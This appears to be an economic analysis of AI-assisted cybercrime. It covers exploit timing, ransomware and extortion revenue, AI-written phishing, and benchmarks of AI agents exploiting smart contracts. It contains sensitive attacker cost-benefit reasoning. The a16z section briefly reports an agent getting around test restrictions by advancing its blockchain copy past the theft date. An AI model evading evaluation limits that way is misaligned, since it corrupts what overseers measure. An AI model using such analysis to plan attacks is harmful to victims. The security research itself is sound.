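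A single update can also contain many fixes. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, which makes security equipment, had over five times as many patches as usual, but a customer may need to install it only once. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) cites forecasters who expected the work to roughly double for teams that maintain code but stay steady for teams that patch live systems. They expected far fewer vulnerabilities than 2026 has produced, so their forecast of steady work may also have been optimistic.

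### When someone else finds the same flaw

A zero-day also loses value when someone else finds it. The best-known measurements predate AI agents. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of RAND examined more than 200 zero-day exploits, most of them from a private stock. They estimated that a zero-day survived an average of 6.9 years after its initial discovery, and that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stock in a year. That lifespan is about 40 times as long as a system with a published flaw stays open, which is 62 days on average if the median time to patch is 43 days. The 5.7% is a low estimate of rediscovery because it misses anyone who found a flaw and didn't disclose it.

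At that rate, an attacker who holds a zero-day for a month has a 0.5% chance of losing it to rediscovery. If outsiders found half of the stockpiled zero-days each year, the chance would be 5.6% a month. Waiting for a better target would then cost more, so attackers would probably use their zero-days sooner.

AI may already have raised the rate, but the evidence is hard to interpret. By September, Garrity had identified 18 flaws on Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Entries marked as duplicates then jumped from two to 1,670 by November, which VulnCheck took as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that many reported findings were duplicates of the company's own other findings, so the count overstates rediscovery by outsiders. In Echo's test, three models mostly found different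 issues, which also suggests that overlap may be modest outside the most heavily searched programs. None of these figures is a yearly rate, so they can't be used to work out how far 5.7% is out of date.

### Faster patching compared with more expensive attempts

With the decay model in place of a fixed w, the break-even value becomes

V* = (k + c · e^(λd) / (ρ · S)) / m

Halving the patching time doubles λ, which multiplies the search cost by another e^(λd), or 1/w, while doubling the cost of an attempt multiplies it by two. The two measures are equally effective when w is one half, which happens when the attacker's delay equals the median time to patch. The table uses the earlier example, with attempts at $3, a hit rate of 0.1%, $2,000 of costs per success and an attacker who keeps half the value. The median time to patch is 43 days.

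| Exploit ready after | Break-even value | With patching time halved | With attempt cost doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $10,100 | $10,200 | $16,200 |
| 7 days | $10,700 | $11,500 | $17,400 |
| 43 days | $16,000 | $28,000 | $28,000 |
| 86 days | $28,000 | $100,000 | $52,000 |

Faster patching is a much better defence than raising the attempt cost if the attacker needs three months. For an agent that needs a day, halving the patching time raises the break-even value by only about $100, while doubling the attempt cost raises it by $6,100. Defenders would have to patch half of their systems within about a day to get the same increase from faster patching. If they could double all of the attacker's costs, including the $2,000, the break-even value would double in every row.

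When an attempt costs three cents, the break-even value is already close to its floor of $4,000. For an exploit that is ready after 43 days, either measure raises the break-even value by only $120. Faster patching still reduces the number of victims and therefore the total profit.

The table also assumes that the attacker strikes every target on the day the exploit is ready. Many attackers need time to work through their targets. If an attacker starts at once and reaches a fraction a of the open systems each day, while owners patch a fraction λ, the attacker eventually gets a / (a + λ) of them. At 1% a day and a median patching time of 43 days, the share is 38%, and halving the patching time lowers it to 24%. At 20% a day, halving the patching time lowers the share only from 93% to 86%. Faster patching therefore protects far fewer systems from an attacker who can afford to run many agents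 at once than from one who is short of labour.

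## What a successful attack earns after the costs of collecting the money

Criminals known as initial access brokers break into company networks and sell the access to others at low prices. The average price was $439 in early 2026, down from about $1,400 in 2023, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. The article also cites Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, which found that brokers received about $14 million in 2025 and ransomware gangs about $820 million. These totals exaggerate the difference because many gangs get in without a broker, but most of the money still comes from what attackers do after the break-in.

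### Four ways to turn access into money

A ransomware gang has to spread through the victim's network, encrypt the files, negotiate a payment and launder it. AI can do much of the technical work and the writing. Researchers saw gangs experimenting with AI negotiators in mid-2025, according to Chainalysis' *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026). But the victim still has to believe that paying will restore the files, and the gang needs someone to launder the money.

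In data extortion, the attacker threatens to publish stolen files instead of encrypting the victim's data. AI can sort the files, but Silent Ransom, one of the most successful groups of 2026, relied heavily on people. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes how the group's members phoned law firms while posing as IT support. Some walked into offices and copied files from the computers there. AI could perhaps make the phone calls, but a person would still have to visit the office.

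Attackers can also sell stolen passwords, which takes little work but leaves most of the profit to the buyer. Using an agent to find the passwords doesn't create demand for them.

Payment fraud, such as tricking an employee into paying a false invoice, requires an account to receive the money. Herley's money mules provide such accounts, and AI may partly replace them. According to The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*, a deepfake that can impersonate someone in an online identity check costs about $20, takes half an hour, and defeats standard checks 58% of the time. If every try costs $20, an accepted identity costs about $34 on average. The bank or exchange can still freeze the account afterwards.

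Chainalysis' *2026 Crypto Crime Report Introduction* (2026) describes specialised networks that sell laundering as a service to criminals. Launderers handled more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, $16.1 billion of it through Chinese-language networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). Launderers take a share of each ransom, but ransom payments came to about 1% of that total, so a shortage of launderers probably wouldn't stop ransomware from growing.

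### What victims pay

Ransomware gangs are attacking more victims without earning more money. Chainalysis traced $820 million in payments in 2025, 8% less than in 2024, while the number of victims that gangs claimed rose by 50%, so revenue per claimed victim fell by about 39%. Chainalysis expects to raise the 2025 total to around $900 million as it identifies more payments, which would make the fall about a third. Herley and Florêncio's fishing comparison predicts this pattern when too many attackers pursue the same victims, although better backups would also produce it. The number of victims has kept rising, and *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a record 2,830 in the third quarter of 2026.

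Estimates of the share of victims who pay range from a fifth to over half. *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) gives the latest figures from Coveware, which handles extortion cases for victims. The table compares them with figures from the security company GuidePoint, reported in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026), and from Verizon, cited in *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026). The two highest estimates come from the security companies Sophos (2026) and Proofpoint, whose estimate is reported in SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026).

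| Data from | Victims counted | Share that paid | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coveware, third quarter of 2026 | Its own cases | Just over 20% | Average $1,025,278, median $400,000 |
| GuidePoint, third quarter of 2026 | 29 negotiations | Just under 21% | Average $321,000 |
| Chainalysis, 2025 | Claimed attacks and traced payments | 28% | Median about $60,000 |
| Verizon, 2026 report | Ransomware breaches it examined | 31% | – |
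| Sophos, 2026 | Victims whose data was encrypted | 48% | – |
| Proofpoint, 2026 | Organisations facing extortion | 54% | – |

The 48% payment rate Sophos found covers only victims whose data was encrypted, which happened in 56% of attacks. If no other victims paid, the rate across all attacks was 27%, close to the figures from Chainalysis and Verizon. Payment sizes differ partly because Chainalysis can trace payments from victims who never hired a negotiator, many of whom are probably small.

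Larger payments have not always made up for more victims refusing to pay. In the third quarter of 2026, about six of GuidePoint's 29 clients paid an average of $321,000, or $66,000 per case when those who paid nothing are included. A year earlier, half of its 18 clients had paid an average of $240,000, or $120,000 per case. GuidePoint's sample is small and consists mostly of severe cases.

An attacker's expected income depends on the average payment, which a few large payments can raise far above the median. Coveware reported an average payment of $1,880,612 and a median of $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter the average fell by 45% while the median more than doubled.

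Suppose 20% of a gang's victims pay an average of $1,025,278, as Coveware's clients did in the third quarter. The gang then collects an average of about $205,000 per victim. The ransomware provider takes about 20% of that, leaving about $164,000. If a launderer then charges 10%, a figure invented for this example, the gang keeps about $148,000. The collection share, m, is therefore 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 14.4%.

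At the same rates, a small firm that would pay $10,000 brings in only $1,440 on average. If negotiating and other work cost $2,000 per victim, the gang loses $560 on each such firm, before counting the cost of finding it. An AI negotiator that cut the $2,000 to $100 would turn the loss into a gain of $1,340. For the larger victims, the same saving would raise income by only about 1%.

### More victims without more money

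AI agents could help a gang break into many organisations at once, but judging by past campaigns of this kind, the share of victims who pay may collapse. The gang Cl0p has repeatedly exploited zero-days in widely used business software to steal data from every organisation it could reach. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates how many victims paid. The last column is the product of the two before it.

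| Software attacked | Organisations affected | Share that paid | Implied number of payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | Over 100 | About 25% | At least 25 |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | About 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None recorded | – |

The exploit for the first campaign reportedly cost a few hundred thousand dollars, and Cl0p probably earned tens of millions from it. MOVEit may have produced even more payers, because the increase in victims outweighed the drop in the share who paid. If nobody paid in the Cleo campaign, Cl0p would have made no profit even with a free exploit. Coveware sees only some of the victims, though, so a few may have paid without its knowledge.

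Coveware partly explains the decline by noting that many MOVEit victims could work out for themselves what Cl0p had taken, and that the Cleo data was not very sensitive. Neither explanation fits Cl0p's 2025 campaign against Oracle's business software. The data was often sensitive and most victims couldn't tell what was missing, but few even replied. Coveware thinks organisations have learned that paying doesn't remove their legal duty to report a breach or stop criminals from keeping the data.

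High-volume attacks can still be profitable when victims need their files back. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) reports that the Akira gang, which encrypts files, attacked record numbers of mid-sized companies, demanded relatively low ransoms, and had an above-average payment rate. Cheap AI break-ins would probably be worth more to a gang like Akira than to one that only steals data.

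### Why losses are a poor guide to revenue

Most of what victims lose never reaches the attacker. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover halted car production and caused over $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times what Chainalysis traced to all ransomware gangs that year. Sophos puts the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack at $1.7 million. That is about eight times the $205,000 an attacker would collect from the average victim at Coveware's rates, though the two companies studied different victims.

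*Who Pays?*, Surnow's analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists some of the largest known ransoms. Colonial Pipeline paid $4.4 million in 2021, the casino company Caesars paid $15 million in 2023, and the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges paid $19 million in 2026. Surnow also describes a data breach that cost the credit company Equifax $221.5 million in the short term, at least $575 million in settlements and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements, none of which went to the attackers.

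The gap may also reflect bad estimates of losses. Florêncio and Herley explained in *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011) that a few people suffer most of the losses from cybercrime, so surveys depend heavily on a handful of answers. In a survey of 1,000 people, a single false claim of a $50,000 loss adds $10 billion to an estimate for a population of 200 million.

A recent estimate shows how much such scaling up can matter. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports a Consumer Federation of America figure over seven times the losses reported to the FBI. It includes $80.7 billion in losses involving cryptocurrency. Yet Chainalysis had traced only $14 billion to cryptocurrency scams worldwide in 2025, and expected the total to exceed $17 billion, according to Asia Times. Chainalysis misses payments to wallets it hasn't identified, but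 it would have to miss most scam payments to explain a gap this large. The higher figure therefore probably overstates what attackers can expect to earn.

### What a model can find in stolen email

AI might raise the value of a break-in by finding sensitive data that ordinary software misses. Carlini and colleagues tested this on about half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of the energy company Enron. A conventional tool for detecting sensitive data cost $1.50 to run and found slightly over 300 passwords, with just under 70% of its reports correct. A language model cost $60 to $100 and found over 600, with more than 95% correct.

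To cover the extra cost of $58.50 to $98.50, the roughly 300 additional passwords must bring in 20 to 33 cents each. Carlini and colleagues put the break-even value somewhat higher, at about 40 cents per password. For credit card numbers, they put it at $4.48 each. They assumed that checking the results was free. If a worker paid $60 an hour spends a minute checking each report, the break-even value rises to about a dollar per password.

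Carlini and colleagues warn that people emailed passwords much more often in Enron's time, so the exact figures probably don't apply to a modern inbox. The model's advantage may be larger in other languages. When the researchers translated a sample of documents into Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, the conventional tool found only 21 passwords in each language. The model's results varied by no more than 6% across ten languages.

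The model could also find secrets that no password detector would recognise. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's emails and prompted it to describe the people that employee wrote to. It correctly identified one man who was having an affair with a colleague. Reading everyone's email this way would cost several thousand dollars. At $3,000, that is $20 per employee, and if prices fell tenfold each year, it would be 20 cents after two years.

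The cost of a useful discovery depends heavily on the material searched. A model searched 680 Enron audio recordings for at most $15 and found three clearly incriminating conversations, at a cost of at most $5 each. In another test, a model searched a million random images from the web at about a cent per image and found 12 with real financial information, at a cost of more than $800 each. Files from one person's computer should be a better source than random images, but most people may have nothing that a blackmailer could use.

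### Whether tailored extortion raises the ransom

Carlini and colleagues expect tailored extortion, which would let an attacker charge each victim a different price. The attacker could use stolen accounts to judge how much each victim can afford. Suppose nine victims would pay up to $20,000 and one would pay up to $200,000. Demanding $20,000 from everyone brings in $200,000. Demanding $200,000 from everyone brings in the same amount, because only one victim pays. Charging each victim the most they would pay brings in $380,000.

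If an attacker earns an average of $148,000 per company, and reading the victim's files raises that by 1%, the attacker gains $1,480, far more than the $20 it cost to read one Enron employee's email. If the attacker earns only $25 from the average home user, reading the files would have to raise that by 80% to recover the same $20. Tailored extortion is therefore likely to become profitable against companies first, and against ordinary people only as models get cheaper.

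The incident response company Arete told Chainalysis that some gangs were already analysing stolen data to make more specific threats. Median payments rose more than fourfold in 2025, but The Record attributes the increase to gangs focusing on larger victims. Just 15% of Coveware's clients paid in the second quarter of 2026 when the attacker had only stolen data, a record low that counts against Carlini and colleagues' prediction. Criminals can use models to make their threats more specific, but they still can't prove to victims that they will delete the files.

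### Phishing that AI writes for each person

Tailored phishing shows more directly how AI changes the return on each message. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) compared four kinds of phishing email. Generic emails persuaded 12% of recipients to click a link, and emails written by human experts persuaded 54%. An AI system that researched each recipient and wrote the email without help also persuaded 54%, and human assistance raised this to 56%. The study had 101 participants, so the small differences mean little. Heiding and colleagues estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable for large campaigns.

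The advantage depends on the size of the campaign. The table uses the study's click rates and invented values for everything else. One click in 50 leads to a $500 payment, so a click is worth $10. A generic email costs one cent. A person paid $20 an hour spends half an hour on each tailored email. An AI system writes one for 40 cents after a setup cost of $2,000.

| Emails sent | Profit from generic emails | Profit when a person tailors them | Profit when AI tailors them |
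|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $119 | −$460 | −$1,500 |
| 1,000 | $1,190 | −$4,600 | $3,000 |
| 10,000 | $11,900 | −$46,000 | $48,000 |

AI becomes more profitable than generic email at about 525 messages. But a click earns nothing until the attacker collects the money, and the $48,000 depends on collecting from 108 victims. If the attacker has 20 money mules who can each handle two transfers, either campaign can collect from at most 40 victims, for a total of $20,000. Finding those 40 takes about 16,700 generic emails, which cost $167. AI needs only 3,700 emails, but they cost about $3,500, including setup. With so few mules, the attacker would earn more from generic email unless AI found victims who would each lose at least $83 more.

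Newer evidence comes from cryptocurrency scams. Operations with traceable payments to AI vendors took in $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for the others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*. That is about 4.5 times the revenue, but The Next Web reports that these operations were also nine times as active, so they earned about half as much for the same amount of activity. Larger operations may also be more likely to buy AI tools, so the comparison can't show how much revenue AI added.

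Asia Times reports that the average scam payment rose from $782 in 2024 to $2,764 in 2025. Total revenue rose only from $12 billion to $14 billion, which implies that the number of payments fell by about two thirds. Scammers may have become better at choosing or persuading wealthy victims, and AI could help with both.

### Prices, trust and the risk of arrest

If AI makes break-ins easier, attackers who sell access or stolen data will compete with many more sellers. Darkweb IQ, the firm behind the $439 average price, attributes the fall in price partly to AI-assisted tools and an oversupply of cheap access. It also told Chainalysis that powerful access to large companies still sells for a high price. An agent that produces many ordinary break-ins may therefore lower the price each one brings.

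Attackers who demand payment have to overcome victims' growing distrust. Police who took down the LockBit gang in 2024 found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. In 2026, leaked chat logs from Silent Ransom revealed the identities of several victims who had paid to keep their breaches secret. SC Media reports that 22% of British organisations that paid faced further extortion. AI could increase this distrust by helping small new gangs enter the business, since victims have little reason to trust a gang they have never heard of.

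The amount a victim can pay also limits what an attacker can collect. Coveware found that small and mid-sized organisations were more likely to pay when attacked, but could not afford large sums. AI can't raise a victim's limit, though it can help an attacker get closer to it.

Governments can raise an attacker's costs without preventing break-ins. In 2025, American and European authorities sanctioned or indicted people who ran hosting and laundering services for ransomware gangs. A gang that loses a hosting provider or launderer has to pay to replace it. The Next Web reports $4.4 billion in frozen Tether, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, and nearly 5,800 arrests across 97 countries in the wider campaign against scams.

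Using many agents may lower an attacker's expected cost of arrest per successful attack. Suppose a gang has a 10% chance each year of an arrest that would cost it $5 million in lost money and future income. The expected cost is $500,000 a year, which is $5,000 per success if the gang has 100 successes and $50 if it has 10,000. A gang that replaces people with agents also has fewer members who could inform on it. But every extra victim and payment gives investigators more evidence, which raises the chance of arrest. If the expected cost of arrest rises in proportion to the number of successes, it stays at $5,000 per success, which is more than many small victims would pay.

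## Smart contracts: a market where attack profits can be measured

Few companies reveal what they paid an attacker, so most estimates of attack profits rest on partial evidence. Thefts from smart contracts, the programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, are better documented because a blockchain is a public ledger that many computers keep in agreement. These contracts run exchanges, lending services and other businesses, together called decentralised finance (DeFi). Gervais and Zhou estimate that these contracts hold over $111 billion.

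Researchers can copy a blockchain from any past moment and have an AI agent run an exploit on the copy without moving real money. If the agent ends with more money than it started with, the exploit works, so nobody has to check the agent's reports by hand. Researchers can therefore observe almost every term in the profit equation.

| Term | How researchers can observe it |
|---|---|
| Attempt cost (c) | The price of the tokens the agent used |
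| Hit rate (ρ · S) | Working exploits divided by contracts tried |
| Open-window chance (w) | The ledger records when a flaw appeared and when someone used it |
| Value (V) | The money the exploit moves on the copy |
| Collection share (m) and cost per success (k) | Partly visible, because stolen money moves between public addresses |

Incidence, ρ, is harder to measure separately, because a flaw that nobody has found leaves no trace.

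### SCONE-bench: 405 past thefts

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a test made from 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. It was a project of the Anthropic Fellows Program and MATS, which both train AI safety researchers. An agent has an hour to find a flaw in a contract and write an exploit. Ten models, with eight tries each, together exploited 207 of the contracts (51%) and took a simulated $550.1 million.

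The models' training data may have included reports of many of these thefts. Of the 34 contracts that attackers exploited after that data ended, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19, for up to $4.6 million. Xiao and colleagues calculate that leading models' simulated revenue on the 2025 cases doubled about every 1.3 months over the preceding year.

That growth rate depends heavily on two of the 19 contracts, FPC and WebKeyDAO, which account for 92% of the money. The other 17 yielded about $370,000 in total. If the roughly $5,000 that models could take a year earlier came from contracts other than those two, revenue from the rest doubled about every 1.9 months, growing 74-fold in a year instead of 920-fold.

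The profit from FPC also depended on how thorough the agent was. GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus attacked every pool of money that the same flaw exposed. Each result would count as one success. Opus made about $3.7 million in total on the cases it was eligible for, so its 12 other successes brought in around $200,000 combined.

None of these figures is a profit, because the benchmark contains only contracts with known flaws.

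### 2,849 live contracts, two flaws and $218

To measure profit, Xiao and colleagues had agents search contracts with no known flaws. They started with the 9.4 million contracts created on Binance Smart Chain between April and October 2025. They kept the 2,849 that issued a standard type of token, had traded in September, had published source code and had at least $1,000 available on exchanges for trading their tokens.

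GPT-5 examined each contract once, on a copy of the blockchain, at a total cost of $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. It found two new flaws and wrote exploits worth $3,694.

| | Total | Per success |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated revenue | $3,694 | $1,847 |
| Model cost | $3,476 | $1,738 |
| Profit | $218 | $109 |

Two successes are too few to establish that such a search is profitable on average. If the finds are independent rare events, the 95% range for the expected number in a search of this size is about 0.24 to 7.2, so the cost per success could be anywhere from about $480 to $14,400. The two flaws were worth about $2,500 and $1,200, so finding only one would have meant a loss. Even if two finds were the true average, a repeat search of similar contracts would find one flaw or none 41% of the time.

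The cost also excludes building the agent. In the simulation, the agent had a million units of the blockchain's own currency, worth more than $1 billion at the time. Real attackers can often borrow what they need through a flash loan, which they take out and repay within a single transaction, but not every exploit allows this.

The $218 is also hard to scale up. GPT-5 had searched every contract that passed the filters, and the next 20,651 had less than $1,000 available for trading. Searching those at $1.22 each would have cost about $25,200. At the same hit rate, GPT-5 would have found 14 or 15 flaws, and if none yielded more than $1,000, the attacker would have lost at least $10,700. At a tenth of the price per contract, the same search would break even with flaws worth an average of $174. Cheaper attempts would thus make it worthwhile to search many low-value contracts that were not worth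 searching in 2025.

Xiao and colleagues expect costs to fall quickly. Across four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens per successful exploit fell by 70.2%, and they infer that an attacker could get about 3.4 times as many exploits for the same money as six months earlier. That inference doesn't hold for an attacker who doesn't know which contracts are vulnerable, because the token figures cover only successful runs. In a search of this kind, GPT-5 found nothing in 2,847 of its 2,849 runs. The attacker would save more with a better filter for choosing contracts, or a model that gives up sooner on sound ones.

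### What happened to the two flaws

The more valuable flaw let anyone credit themselves with extra tokens. The developers didn't answer when Xiao and colleagues tried to warn them. While the researchers were arranging a rescue with SEAL, a group of security volunteers, an anonymous hacker recovered the money and returned it to its owners. At the contract's peak in June, the flaw would have been worth nearly $19,000, so an attacker who had searched the contract then would have earned far more than the whole October search did.

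The other flaw let anyone withdraw fees meant for someone else. Xiao and colleagues found no way to contact the contract's developer. Four days after the agent's discovery, a real thief used the flaw to take about $1,000.

Other people therefore found both flaws at about the same time as the agents. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 had also found the same two flaws. If two attackers had each run one of these models, with an even chance of reaching each flaw first, each could have expected $1,847 in revenue. The one using GPT-5 would have lost an average of $1,629 after paying for the search. Searching the contracts may have been profitable only for someone with little competition.

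### A1: what success costs when every contract has a flaw

Gervais and Zhou had tested their agent A1 several months earlier, in June and July 2025. They ran it twice with each of six models on 36 past thefts, and the 432 runs cost $335 in total. The agent could try up to five exploits per run and learn from each failure. At least one model succeeded on 26 of the 36 contracts.

The cost per run varied more than a hundredfold. The table uses their success rates to calculate what a working exploit would cost if only one contract in 1,000 had a flaw. The last column adds the $3 per contract that Gervais and Zhou allow for overheads such as servers.

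| Model | Cost per run | Success rate | Cost per exploit, tokens only | Cost per exploit with overheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | $3.59 | 54.2% | $6,600 | $12,200 |
| o3 | $0.35 | 43.1% | $810 | $7,800 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.56 | 25.0% | $2,200 | $14,200 |
| Qwen3 MoE | $0.03 | 18.1% | $170 | $16,800 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $0.10 | 16.7% | $600 | $18,600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.03 | 15.3% | $200 | $19,800 |

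On token prices alone, the cheapest models are easily the best value. With overheads included, a run by a weak model costs almost as much as one by o3 and succeeds less than half as often. An attacker with cheap infrastructure would probably choose a small model, while one who pays $3 per contract in overheads would choose o3. The comparison assumes all exploits are equally valuable, although weaker models probably find the easier flaws that rival attackers also find.

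The assumed incidence of 0.1% looks reasonable. GPT-5's hit rate in the live search was 0.07%, so if it exploited about half of the flawed contracts, the incidence ρ was about 0.14%. But this estimate is based on only two finds, so the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

A1 also collected much less than real thieves did. Thieves took about $8.6 million from SafeMoon in 2023, while A1 made $10,340 from the same contract. Gervais and Zhou designed A1 to find exploits rather than to maximise revenue. Ordinary software had already automated some of this work before language models could write exploits. ItyFuzz, a conventional testing tool, exploited 10 of the 27 contracts in one established set, compared with 17 for A1. An attacker who already has such a tool gains only from the additional contracts that A1 can exploit.

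### How much delay costs

Gervais and Zhou measured how long each flaw was exploitable before the theft by replaying the exploit on earlier and earlier copies of the blockchain to find when it first worked. They could do this for 19 thefts. About half of these attack windows lasted more than 24 days, and 83% lasted over an hour.

They then simulated what happens when an agent starts late. For o3-pro, the chance of producing an exploit before the window closes falls from 46.5% with no delay to 21.0% after a week. The abstract gives a fall from 86–89% to 6–21%, but those ranges measure different things. The first is the chance that a run with no delay finishes before the window closes, whether or not it produces an exploit. The second is the chance of finishing in time after a week's delay, multiplied by the model's success rate. Applying the same multiplication to o3-pro with no delay (85.9%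 × 54.2%) gives the 46.5%.

Dividing by the success rate gives the timing chance alone, which is w in the break-even formula. It falls from 86% to 39%, mostly in the first day. Even this decline may be too steep, because if about half of the windows lasted more than 24 days, about half should still be open after seven days.

Gervais and Zhou also say that o3-pro stays profitable at an incidence of 0.1% even when it starts 30 days late. This is inconsistent with their own figures. They cap revenue at $20,000 per exploit, so at 0.1% incidence the average contract yields at most $20, before multiplying by the chance of success. Analysing each contract costs $6, including overheads.

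| Delay | Chance of an exploit in time | Chance of finishing in time (w) | Maximum revenue per contract | Profit after $6 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 86% | $9.30 | $3.30 |
| 12 hours | 30.0% | 55% | $6.00 | $0 |
| 1 day | 27.0% | 50% | $5.40 | −$0.60 |
| 7 days | 21.0% | 39% | $4.20 | −$1.80 |

The break-even delay is therefore about 12 hours. A longer delay can't improve the result, so the loss after 30 days is at least $1.80 per contract. In the caption to the paper's profit chart, the incidence needed for a 30-day delay is 0.6%, six times the figure in the paper's text.

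Even $20,000 is a high estimate of the average. At the capped average of about $9,100 calculated earlier and an incidence of 0.1%, o3-pro would bring in $4.23 per contract with no delay, for a net loss of $1.77. To break even, it would need an incidence of about 0.14% with no delay and 0.31% with a week's delay. These figures use 2025 prices, and cheaper tokens would help only until the $3 of overheads became the main expense.

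### What newer models can do

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 541 past thefts from nine blockchains and tested newer models on 200 of them. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, took a simulated $57.4 million at an average cost of $2.39 per case. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro took $44.7 million at $0.37 per case, so an attacker who avoided closed models would have given up less than a quarter of the money. Running all 200 cases cost about $478 with GPT-5.5 and $74 with DeepSeek.

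Here too, every contract had a known flaw, and Huang and colleagues told the agents its type and the function that contained it. GPT-5.5 reproduced an average of 43.7% of the real thief's profit, with each case capped at 100%. In a separate test without hints, it identified both the type and the location of the flaw in 37.5% of cases. Multiplying the two percentages suggests that it might reproduce about 16% of the profit without hints. This is only a rough estimate, because an agent may exploit a flaw it has misclassified, and a flaw that is easy to find may also be easy to exploit.

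Some of the models' ability to find flaws may come from remembering their training data. Huang and colleagues compared thefts from before and after that data ended. Opus 4.7's score for identifying flaws fell from 36.3% on the earlier thefts to 20.9% on the later ones, while its exploit score fell less, from 44.9% to 38.8%.

GPT-5.5 took an average of $287,000 per case, about 155 times what GPT-5 earned per flaw in the live search. Better models can't explain most of that difference. A contract enters a benchmark because a thief took enough from it for someone to record the theft, while the live search included whatever money was there.

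Agents do worse when the theft requires a complicated financial manoeuvre. *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, from the venture capital firm a16z crypto, reports a test of agents on 20 cases of price manipulation. In these attacks, the thief briefly distorts a price that a contract relies on, then borrows or trades at the false price. Price manipulation accounts for 23% of the thefts in CyberChainBench.

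An agent using GPT-5.4 at first succeeded in 10 of the 20 cases, but it had been looking up the real thief's transactions. When the researchers blocked that information, it succeeded in two. It succeeded in 14 with guidance the researchers had prepared from the same 20 thefts. On another occasion, the agent got around the restrictions by moving its copy of the blockchain forward to a date after the theft.

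In every failed case, the agent identified the flaw but either couldn't assemble the attack or wrongly concluded that it would be unprofitable. When the researchers counted only profits above $10,000 as success, it gave up on attacks that had earned real thieves over $1 million. When they lowered the threshold to $100, it kept trying and succeeded more often. An attacker could thus improve S by setting a lower profit threshold. However, the test is small, and two successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 32%. It also predates the strongest models of 2026.

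### Thefts in 2026

Thefts that exploit flawed code have become more frequent. The table compares figures by the security company CertiK from its *2025 Skynet Hack3D Report*, its *Hack3d H1 2026 Report* (2026) and Cointelegraph's *Fears of AI-driven DeFi hack epidemic overstated for now* (2026).

| | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change in yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents involving flawed code | 240 | 204 | +70% |
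| In contracts at least a year old | 45 | 73 | +224% |
| In newer contracts | 195 | 131 | +34% |

Attacks on old contracts have increased, as we would expect when searching becomes cheaper. These contracts had been public for a year or more, but the money in them hadn't been enough to justify the time it took to search them. NOMINIS (2026), a report by another security company, also describes attackers treating dormant contracts that still hold money as a dependable source of easy targets. For example, thieves drained Aztec Connect, a discontinued service, twice within days in June, taking about $2.2 million each time, according to zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap*.

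Other causes could produce the same figures. The number of old contracts grows every year, and one successful theft may prompt others to examine similar code. zkSecurity reports that the security company PeckShield counted 16 hacks in January, around 40 a month from April to June and 50 in August. CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026) gives 64 for November. But PeckShield's counts include stolen keys and attacks on exchanges, so they can't show how much of the rise comes from flawed code.

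Losses have not risen with the number of attacks. CertiK recorded losses of $1.32 billion in the first half of 2026, 46.8% less than a year earlier. August's 50 hacks took $136 million, an average of $2.7 million each. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) cites figures from Immunefi, which runs bug bounty programmes, showing a record number of incidents but DeFi losses 74% below their 2022 peak. More frequent but smaller thefts are consistent with attackers turning to smaller targets, although a fall in cryptocurrency prices would also reduce the dollar value of the average theft.

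Most of the stolen money doesn't come from flawed contracts. Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026) counts about $764 million stolen in the second quarter. According to Cointelegraph, Hacken traced 88.3% of that to compromised keys, signers and infrastructure, which leaves roughly $89 million for everything else. *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) reports that 11 wallet breaches accounted for $207.6 million of the $268.2 million CertiK recorded that month. October's total of $6.48 billion came almost entirely from a single hack of the exchange Binance. An agent that only reads contracts therefore competes for a small part of the total.

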